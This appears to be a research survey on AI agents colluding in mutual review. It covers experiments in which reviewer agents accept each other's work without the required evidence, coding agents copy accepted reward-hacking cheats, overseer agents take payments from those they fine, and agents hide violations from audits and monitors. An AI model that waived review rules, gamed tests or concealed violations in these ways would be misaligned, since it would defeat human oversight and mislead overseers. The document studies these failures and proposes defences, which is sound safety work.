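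Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to keep rejecting. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that was trading approvals would have stopped accepting when its partner kept rejecting.

Fully opposed payoffs would not help either. If each agent received the points for its own verdict minus the points for the other's, the payoffs would always add up to zero, but accepting would still be worth 7.4 points more than rejecting. Kovařík's remedy removes the gain from sparing an opponent, whereas the problem here is what the reward measures. The designers want verdicts based on the log, but they reward verdicts that match the truth, which a reviewer can usually produce without the log. This is a Goodhart failure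 even though every verdict is scored correctly.

The derivation also predicts that the temptation grows as agents get better at their tasks. The comparison of ten models loosely fits this prediction. The five that solved the most tasks accepted each other's work in 68% to 83% of episodes, while only Gemini 3.7 Flash exceeded 56% among the other five. This evidence is weak, though, because there are only ten models and they differ in many other ways.

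### Why a penalty for mistakes is fragile

An obvious remedy is to punish reviewers for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues work out how large the punishment must be. Let a correct verdict earn +1 and a wrong one −1, and let the acceptance of faulty work cost an extra λ. Without the log, accepting is worth

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ),

and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − p. Rejecting is the better choice only if

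λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Share of work that is correct | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The threshold grows without limit because the penalty applies only to faulty work, which becomes rarer as agents improve. A penalty of 12 would be enough when 87% of work is sound. If training raised that share to 90%, the threshold would be 16, and agents would again do better to accept work without checking it. Developers would have to keep raising the penalty, and rare but enormous losses make the training signal noisy.

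*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes similar penalties to discourage guessing. If developers want a model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, they can deduct 9 points for a wrong answer, give 1 for a right one and give nothing for "I don't know". A model that is 95% confident then answers, as intended. Under a review rule, however, the reviewer must see the log no matter how confident it is.

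Accepting another agent's work unread may be sensible if λ reflects the real harm of accepting faulty work and the other agent is right 99% of the time. The best reason to require a review anyway is that p is an average over past work, so it is a poor guide when the other agent starts to cheat or meets a new kind of task. Those are the cases in which developers most want a review.

### Is it collusion?

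Mutual acceptance in this game is collusion in the sense used here, but economists usually require more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard view that collusion involves rewards and punishments, in which firms keep prices high because rivals would retaliate against undercutting. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) requires that the agents earn more than they would in equilibrium, at a third party's expense. Mutual acceptance meets neither requirement, because nobody punishes a rejection and the agents earn exactly what they would in the equilibrium of a single round.

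The best-known example of collusion between learning programs may not pass the first test. In simulated markets, pairs of simple programs learn to charge high prices. If an experimenter forces one program to cut its price, the other cuts too, and both then return to the high price, which looks like punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs, then forced one program to *raise* its price instead. In 960 pairs, the other program responded with the same kind of cut. They also calculated that the best possible deviation would increase a program's profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try that deviation, not because retaliation deters it.

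Unlike the pricing programs, the reviewers have nothing to gain by deviating. More experimentation might lead the pricing programs to undercut each other, but it would only confirm to the reviewers that accepting work earns them more reward.

Other authors use "collusion" more broadly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that sellers can reach near-monopoly prices without threats. One seller commits to a standard learning algorithm, and the other chooses the most profitable way to set prices against it, which can be as simple as drawing from a fixed set of prices. They suggest that the definition of collusion may have to include such cases. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues include unwanted cooperation between agents that have no reason to compete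 because their interests are complementary, which describes the review game well.

The reviewers' cooperation does not seem to extend beyond accepting unchecked work. In one of Cahyono's tests with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that its partner would lose 10 points if it answered "no". Agents with a history of mutual acceptance had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier acceptance. The agents accepted only 2 of 27 faulty answers offered this way.

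Some agents reason in terms of favours. One in Luo and colleagues' experiments planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", but the payoffs would have led it to accept anyway. This behaviour can be called "collusion" as long as the word does not imply that a pact causes it. Developers who searched only for secret agreements would miss most of the cases, because each agent has an incentive to accept even without an agreement.

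### Is the rule a fair test?

Cahyono calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". The agents can follow the rule by rejecting every time, but they would earn little reward. The rule takes priority, since each agent's instructions are to maximise its reward while complying with the rule.

A better objection is that the rule and the feedback give a rejection different meanings. Under the rule, an agent rejects work when the required evidence is missing, but the feedback treats a rejection as a claim that the work is faulty. The agent has no way to report that it cannot tell whether the work is sound, and if it rejects sound work because a log is missing, it is told that it "reached the wrong verdict".

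Such an option can greatly reduce cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification and told them to follow the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a problem for a human and stop. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A third verdict might similarly reduce unchecked acceptance in the review game, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Cahyono offered their agents one.

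Impossible tasks also let researchers count violations without relying on a fallible judge, because every pass in *ImpossibleBench* and every acceptance in the main version of the review game breaks the instructions.

Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the complete log could be sent. Reviewers received it only half the time, and 47.5% of all verdicts were acceptances without it. In some of these cases the log had arrived almost complete or in a slightly different format, but a more lenient check still gives 35.0%. These agents could have asked for the missing log, so an impossible rule does not explain why they accepted the work.

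### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues' remedy, PROVE, trains agents with a reward that depends on whether the required evidence arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always scores one point more than accepting, so p no longer matters. When the log can be sent, a reviewer that obtains it and judges correctly earns +1, which is better than rejecting everything. The training algorithm uses these new scores to adjust the model's weights, but the agents never see them. They still see the game's original points and feedback.

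PROVE also scores each call to the model separately, because a single score for a long run can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks the rule once in each of three runs and twice in a fourth. An algorithm that scores whole runs would reinforce everything in the three better runs, including the violations. PROVE instead compares each call with the corresponding call in other attempts at the same tasks, and gives it credit for what it can influence:

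- a verdict receives its own score from the table;
- a message receives the average score of the two agents' verdicts;
- a private note receives the score of the agent's next verdict;
- a call that works on the agent's own task receives +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not.

Credit for the agent's own task matters because the agent uses the same weights to do its task and to review. A third of the way through training, agents that received this credit solved 86.7% of their tasks, while agents trained without it solved 80.8%. The agents without it also accepted each other's work in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for agents that received it.

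### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, and tested it on new sequences of ten.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with mutual acceptance | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows come from the version in which the log cannot fit, and the last row combines both versions. The small drop in task success is well within the margin of error, which ranges from a 5.2-point loss to a 4.0-point gain. The effect also lasted beyond the length of the training runs. In the last four episodes, trained pairs accepted each other's work 2.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for untrained pairs.

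The trained behaviour persisted under modest changes to the game. When Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or halved the message limit, mutual acceptance never occurred, and when they doubled the limit it occurred in 1.7% of episodes. The rate among untrained agents in the same settings was 40% to 52%. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so it does not need a partner that also follows the rule. All of these tests used the same kinds of tasks and required a complete log, so they do not establish that the model would follow a different review rule.

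Trained agents rejected more often, so the misleading message that a rejection was wrong reached them more than three times as often as it reached untrained agents. But they wrote a note relaxing the rule after only 32% of these messages, compared with 78% before training. When they did write one, they accepted in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

### A delivered log may still go unread

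PROVE checks mechanically whether the log has arrived. The software removes the spaces, cuts the log into 50-character pieces, and requires at least 99% of them to appear exactly in the other agent's messages. This check is objective but strict about formatting. When the log could be sent, more than a third of the trained agents' acceptances that it counted as "without the log" had followed a complete log with different formatting marks.

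A more serious limitation is that the check confirms that the log was delivered, not that the reviewer read it. PROVE removes the incentive to approve work when the log is missing, but once the log arrives, it rewards accuracy again and the incentive to approve unchecked work returns. A reviewer that accepts every delivered log unread earns p − (1 − p) on average, or 0.74 when p is 87%, while a perfect reader earns 1. Careful reading therefore adds at most 0.26 points, and only 0.02 when p is 99%.

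The results are consistent with this concern. Reviewers who had received the complete log accepted the work in 92.0% of cases before training and 92.3% after. In the version where the log could be sent, the reported rates imply that reviewers accepted 18 of 26 faulty pieces of work before training and 15 of 28 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the overall improvement in stopping faulty work came from the version in which the trained agents rejected nearly everything. PROVE made the agents follow the rule much more often, but there is only weak evidence that it made them better reviewers.

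The method also needs correct answers, which overseers usually lack, to score verdicts made with the log and to credit agents for their own tasks. Even without correct answers, developers could still penalise agents for accepting work without the log, since this requires only the mechanical check. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and they warn that agents must not be able to tamper with the evidence. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so a deployed system would need something like signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit.

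### Evidence rewards in other tasks

Rewarding only outcomes can also weaken the link between answers and evidence when an agent works alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, studied a model that searches for information before answering questions. Training it only on whether its final answer was correct raised accuracy on all seven sets of questions. But on one set, the share of correct answers backed by text the model had found fell from 84.0% to 42.9%, because the model increasingly answered from memory.

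Their remedy resembles PROVE's separate credit for each call. If the model finds the evidence but answers wrongly, the method penalizes the answer more than the search. A correct answer that ignores available evidence earns slightly less credit. These corrections change the credit for any word by at most 10%. Even so, the average share of correct answers backed by evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%, and average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%. The method depends on known answers, because it counts a passage as evidence if it contains the correct answer.

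*VeriCUA* (2026) does nearly the opposite when training a judge of agents that operate computers. The judge can investigate further before it gives a verdict. If it doesn't, it gets a larger reward for a correct verdict and a larger penalty for a wrong one. This saves effort when the existing evidence is sufficient. But if most work is correct, the judge may also learn to skip the investigation when the evidence is insufficient, unless the penalty is large enough. The required penalty would again depend on how often the work is correct.

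If a reward measures evidence imperfectly, a model can learn to raise the reward without improving the evidence. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. They chose policies simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which facts determined each decision. Training the model on a score based on this calculation raised the quality of its explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 out of 1.

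A later experiment used a cruder reward that checked only whether the facts in the explanation were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight facts although only three mattered. The reward reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. Reviewers trained to cite enough evidence for a verdict could also learn to pad, and an overseer would then have to search the padding for anything that supports the verdict.

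## Why mutual approval persists and spreads

In the review game, agents accept unchecked work because it earns them more reward. If reward were the only cause, the practice should end when the reward does. Cahyono tested this in October 2026. Pairs of agents played until they had twice accepted each other's work without the complete log. Cahyono then saved each pair's record and resumed the game from it several times, changing one thing each time. Because all versions of a pair's game continue from the same record, differences between them do not depend on how the pair came to collude.

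The experiment used 45 saved records, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs in all. Most runs continued for five episodes. The table shows the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
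| Unchecked acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Changing the payoffs

Stopping the reward without notice removes the feedback, but the agents may assume that their verdicts still earn points. A notice at the start of each episode ruled this out by telling them that rewards had ended and that the review rule had not changed. Accepting and rejecting then both earned nothing, and the rule still required rejection. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted anyway.

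GPT-6-Luna's rate fell after the notice in only 8 of its 15 records. Its instructions still included a request to maximise its reward, which might have explained the rest. When Cahyono deleted that request in a further test, the rate was 59%.

The penalty reverses the incentive to accept. Accepting work without the log now earns nothing if the work is correct and loses 10 points if it is faulty. Rejecting it therefore scores better unless the work is certain to be correct, yet most pairs kept accepting it.

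This result is less striking than it looks, because the agents saw only a lower reward, with no explanation, for four episodes. The pairs had taken on average about six, three and seven episodes to start colluding, depending on the model, so four may be too few to unlearn it. An audit message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6-Luna but had a small effect on DeepSeek, and the drop for Gemini could be due to chance.

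### Replacing a partner

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, no pair colluded again, because the new agent always followed the rule and rejected unchecked work. But the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

This comparison shows that the agents were not simply trading approvals, as did Luo and colleagues' test with a partner trained to reject. The new partner had some influence, since the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their old partners (88% and 100%). But when Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes, their acceptance rate stayed at 73%, and none of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the change.

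With the reward still in place, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted each other's work at least twice in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent remained, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek agents returned to collusion in every run under both conditions. Collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model. An operator who replaces one suspect reviewer but leaves the reward unchanged would therefore get only a short period of proper checking.

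In earlier work that Cahyono cites, by contrast, simple pricing programs stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each program had fitted its prices to the rival it trained with.

### What the agents remember

Wiping both memories ended collusion in all 45 records. The models had not changed, so something in the text the agents carried between episodes must have sustained it.

The effect of deleting only part of that text depended on the part and the model. Without the past conversations, mutual acceptance fell to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek. Without the reasons agents gave for their verdicts, it fell to 26% for GPT-6-Luna and barely changed for the other two. Deleting the private notes did little in any model, with rates of 66%, 100% and 90%. This is surprising because a note relaxing the rule usually comes just before an agent's first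 unchecked acceptance. The notes may help start the behaviour and then become redundant once the same reasoning appears elsewhere in the record.

A small test on five GPT-6-Luna records suggests that memories of rewarded episodes sustain collusion. After the reward stopped, agents that could remember only their last five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes and in none of the next 25, by which time they no longer remembered any rewarded episode. Agents with full memories colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. Remembering unrewarded episodes in which a pair had colluded was therefore not enough to keep the behaviour going.

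### A convention or a habit

Cahyono describes the behaviour as a convention that each agent sustains through its own record. This explanation fits the evidence better than a response to current payoffs does. But a convention such as driving on the left holds because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. These agents did not need that expectation, since they kept accepting alongside a newcomer that never did. They had learned something like a precedent, accepting a summary as sufficient evidence because it had been sufficient before. The precedent came from past rewards, which explains why it faded when the agents could no longer remember those rewards.

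Mutual approval might also persist simply because language models repeat whatever their recent record contains. Cahyono tested this by cutting off each record before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changing the rule to permit a verdict based on a summary. Despite those rejections, the agents accepted in 88 of the first 90 verdicts. The test is weakest for DeepSeek, whose agents had rejected only about twice before they began to collude.

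As a second check, Cahyono repaired the channel, told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. An agent that merely repeated its last verdict would have accepted the faulty work, but agents with a history of collusion accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. The repair worked immediately, without anyone having to catch a violation first. It removed the reason for accepting a summary, whereas the penalty left the agents with a rule they could satisfy only by rejecting everything.

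The repair may work less well elsewhere. In Luo and colleagues' study, untrained reviewers accepted most faulty work even when complete logs could be sent to them, although many never received the log. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

In further tests on GPT-6-Luna, the precedent did not extend to a new rule that required the other agent to quote the last line of its test output. Agents with a history of collusion nearly always received the line, and they rejected the work all five times they did not. When Cahyono let agents bid up to 30 points for the full log, those with a history of collusion offered 7.2 on average, compared with 10.8 for fresh agents. But agents saved just before they began to collude offered only 6.8, so playing for reward had apparently made them value the log less before they stopped asking for it.

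All the main results come from tasks in which agents check short programs, and from pairs that colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that were slower to start colluding might also be quicker to stop. Cahyono also tested database questions, using five GPT-6-Luna records. Collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended unannounced, but in only 1 of 25 when the agents learned that it had ended. The persistence of collusion seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

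### How one accepted cheat spreads

Cahyono's newcomers learned of their partner's approach through short messages. They rejected at first, although their partners accepted, and changed only through training on the reward. Agents that share a detailed record of past work can adopt a violation much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

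The agents wrote code for problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. In the team experiments, each agent could open a file of its teammates' submissions. The file usually labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected.

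| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Luna often cheated even when it could see no earlier cheat, probably because a sentence in its instructions said that the automatic check would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

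Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two reasons why the others copied. The label may act as permission, or the record may simply supply code that works. Changing only the label partly separates these explanations. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 68%. So the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat after reading about the penalty.

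In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which submissions to accept and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw each cheat with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. By comparison, only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated in Vaid's first experiment, though this later experiment had no group that saw an empty record. A reviewer that catches almost every cheat can therefore keep bad work out of the final product and still pass on the method through its list of rejections. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

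Some cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The gap nearly vanished (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This agrees with Cahyono's finding that the behaviour depends on what remains in memory and that private notes carry little of it.

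### Networks and chains of agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and no submission carried a label. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In this experiment, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

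Warnings helped if they came early. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. A note placed in the record made almost no difference.

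These tasks are unusually favourable to cheating because agents can never pass honestly, so the only successes they can see are cheats. Even without such examples, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied tasks in which honest work can succeed. They trained small open-weight models until the models learned to trick the software that ran the tests, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. After the first step, each agent saw only the passing code of the agent before it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the tricks. On hard tasks, the tricks persisted in several chains after the original examples were gone. In some chains that began with a trick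 for ending the tests early, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the trick more often at later steps, and the justifications in the code became more persuasive.

A simple calculation based on their model shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the passing examples are tricks, and each agent sees k examples. Its chance of seeing a trick is about kx. If it copies a trick it has seen with probability c, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u, the share of tricks among the next passing submissions is about

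x × kc/u.

Tricks spread when kc, the number of examples times the chance of copying, is greater than u, the share of tasks agents can solve. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the share of tricks shrinks by more than a third at each step if agents can solve 80% of tasks, but doubles if they can solve only 25%. Recursive oversight is meant for work near the limit of what the agents can do, where u is low and tricks spread more easily.

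Which models copy cheats seems to depend on the setting. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Vaid tested newer models from the same two companies on a different cheat and found the reverse pattern. A developer could not safely infer from either study that a particular model won't copy cheats.

### Reviewers who share a record

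Vaid's agents wrote code and did not review it, so applying the results to reviewers is an inference. An important similarity is that a reviewer that waives a rule and has its verdict marked as correct leaves behind the same kind of example as a coder whose cheat passes.

If the inference holds, a shared record can undo the benefit of using several reviewers. In Vaid's early experiments, 4% of agents broke the rule when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did so after seeing an accepted violation. Suppose three reviewers had the same rates. If none could see the others' verdicts, all three would waive the rule in about 1 case in 16,000. If they worked in turn and each saw the previous acceptance, all three would waive it in about 1 case in 28, and the designers would count three approvals either way.

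Reviewers still need the record to know what their colleagues have found. Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The equivalent for a review rule would be to record a verdict as correct only after checking that the required evidence arrived. Marking verdicts by outcome alone would make every shortcut that happened to work an example for the next reviewer.

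### Overseers who belong to the group

Agents in the review game also have a stake in the work they judge, because each agent receives the points for both verdicts. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied a more direct conflict of interest, in which the overseer can take payments from those it oversees.

The experiment consisted of 4,320 games, each with five players and 15 rounds. Every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. For each point contributed, the pool paid every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game. Contributing therefore benefited the group but cost the contributor points. One player, the leader, could fine the others for holding back and shared in the pool like everyone else. In some games, players could also send points to the leader, who could accept them and still fine the sender.

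GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment, but only 1.8 if they offered one. Even leaders told to put the group's earnings first followed this pattern, with fines of 2.3 and 0.7. As a rough illustration, if the pool returns 0.5 points to a player for each point they contribute, a player who keeps all 10 points saves 5. A fine of 7.7 turns that into a loss of 2.7, but if a payment of 1 point lowers the fine to 1.8, the player still gains 2.2.

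The players chose whether to offer payments, so the difference in fines alone does not show that the payments bought leniency. Comparing games that allowed payments with games that did not gives stronger evidence. Allowing payments lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions. Players in Claude Haiku 5.5 groups rarely offered payments, but their leaders often imposed fines that cost the group more than the extra contributions were worth.

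Making past behavior public did not solve the problem. Baltaji and Varshney added a scripted player who contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point each round, then let all players see past contributions, offers and fines. This disclosure lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by a further 15.2% when the leader's instructions mentioned only its own payoff, and by 12.4% when they also mentioned the group's. Earnings stayed roughly the same when the leader was told to put the group first. The other players' offers to the leader rose at least ninefold under all three sets of instructions.

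Like Vaid's shared record, disclosure here lets every player see that someone broke the rules and went unpunished. The players could not remove the leader or reverse a decision, so they could do little with this information except imitate the free rider or stop contributing. The experiment disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so it is unclear which of them caused the harm. It also used the same model for every unscripted role in a game. The result is still a reason not to rely on openness alone when the overseer gains from what it overlooks and nobody can overrule it.

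### When verdicts feed into training

The models in Cahyono's and Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so clearing an agent's memory returned it to its original state. If developers train new models on records of past reviews, the behaviour might persist even after memory is cleared. Vaid calls it an open problem whether accepted cheats in a training set produce lasting misalignment.

In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) raise a further possibility, which they label "conceptual and speculative". When several agents interact during reinforcement learning, one agent's help can decide whether another succeeds and earns reward. An agent could in principle influence what training reinforces by helping agents whose behaviour it favours and hindering the rest. Khoriaty and Riché argue that training may do little to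 discourage this, because the agent giving or withholding help might lose little reward of its own, depending on how developers divide the reward. There is no sign that the agents in the review game did this.

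## Audits, enforced rules and tests for withheld criticism

Developers can also act from outside the game, by inspecting a sample of the agents' work and punishing the violations they find. The economist Gary Becker analysed this kind of enforcement in 1968, treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. If a violation is worth G, an audit takes place with probability a, and a caught violator loses S, then breaking the rule does not pay when

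a × S > G.

In the review game, accepting work without the log earns an agent about 7.4 points more than rejecting it. If an outside auditor checks one verdict in ten, a sanction of more than 74 points removes this incentive. If the auditor checks one in a thousand, the sanction must exceed 7,400 points. Developers can therefore audit less often if they raise the sanction.

Such audits can catch an unchecked approval even when the work is correct, so the sanction doesn't have to grow without limit as agents improve, as a penalty for accepting faulty work does. The gain from an unchecked approval never exceeds 10 points, so if the auditor checks one verdict in ten, a sanction above 100 points is always enough to deter it.

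The trade has limits with human offenders, because courts cannot collect more than people own and workers demand extra pay for a job that carries a small risk of ruin. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that these limits do not apply to an AI developer, who writes the agent's training objective and can choose the size of the sanctions in it. But the developer still has to rely on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

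### When agents can hide the evidence

In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it picks the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much effort to spend hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history or working in a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The developer commits in advance to a lottery over audits.

As an invented example, suppose an agent loses 100 points if an audit catches it breaking a rule. The audit always detects an open violation, but hiding the violation takes 4 points of effort and lowers the chance of detection to 20%.

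| Share of work audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden one | Chance of catching the cheaper kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 4.6 | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 2% |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 6% |

An agent that gains 8 points from a violation commits it openly when the audit rate is 3%, hides it at 10%, and gives it up at 30%. Raising the rate from 3% to 10% deters agents that gain between 3 and 6 points, but makes those that still violate harder to catch. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing generally has both effects, and that the remaining violators can also do more harm. Developers who catch fewer violations after increasing audits therefore cannot tell from that number alone how much of the drop is due to deterrence and how much to concealment.

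Rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out before acting whether it faces an audit, and sanctions can exceed the reward for the task.

The sanction needed depends on how much evidence survives. The agent that gains 8 points from a violation spends 4 hiding it, which leaves a net gain of 4, and an audit still has a 20% chance of detecting the violation. The audit rate times the sanction, a × S, must therefore exceed 4/0.2 = 20. With a sanction of 100, the developer has to audit more than 20% of the work. With a sanction of 10,000, just over 0.2% is enough. But if the same 4 points of effort erased the evidence completely, no sanction or audit rate would deter this agent. The developer would have to make concealment harder or the violation less rewarding.

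Predictable audits fail for a different reason. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to find out whether an audit is coming, and violates the rule only when none is. On average it gains 8(1 − a) − 2 points, which is positive unless the developer audits at least 75% of the work. The size of the sanction does not affect this gain because the agent never incurs it. Rare, severe audits are especially vulnerable, since an agent that checks will nearly always find that no audit is coming.

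The size of the sanction matters most on tasks that an agent cannot complete legitimately. If cheating takes no effort, stopping earns nothing, and a caught cheat only forfeits the task's reward, the agent has nothing to lose by cheating. Even if the developer catches 99% of attempts, cheating still earns 1% of the reward on average. A small credit for stopping, worth more than that 1%, would make stopping the better choice. This fits the results in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated less when it could flag a problem and stop. Gans and Holden conclude that in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face the evidence was sound, but the sanctions were too small and the grading was too predictable.

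Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the model is theoretical and that Gans and Holden did not test its remedies in a working company network. The model also assumes that agents understand the audit rules. An agent that learned only from experience might never encounter a rare audit. If the developer audits 0.1% of the work, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 reviews will include no audit.

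Visible audits may help with this. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of detection stops deterring agents when they watch others break a rule for days without consequence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by suspicious behaviour. An auditor could also replay an interaction while disrupting the agents' communication to see whether they still coordinate.

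### Penalties that train agents to conceal

An agent can learn to conceal cheating without weighing consequences or planning ahead. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models developers who penalise cheating during training whenever a monitor detects it. Training then favours whichever behaviour keeps the most reward, including cheating that the monitor tends to miss.

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task but forfeits it if a monitor detects cheating. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Cheating lowers the agent's net reward by 0.05, and concealment lowers it by another 0.05. The average net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for concealed cheating. Honest work yields a net reward of 0.80 on a task the agent can solve and 0 on an impossible one.

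The penalty works on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. But once the agent believes there is more than a 25% chance that a task is impossible, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work. If agents that had always cheated openly on impossible tasks began concealing it, the monitor would flag 30% of runs instead of 90%, even though the agents would still be cheating in every run. To remove the incentive for concealed cheating on those tasks, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it.

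A larger fine helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. In this example, an extra fine of more than twice the reward would be enough if the monitor raised no false alarms. If it also flagged 25% of honest runs, the fine would have to exceed 12 times the reward, and at 30% no fine would work. Becker's approach of using larger fines in place of more audits therefore stops working when the evidence barely distinguishes cheating from honest behaviour.

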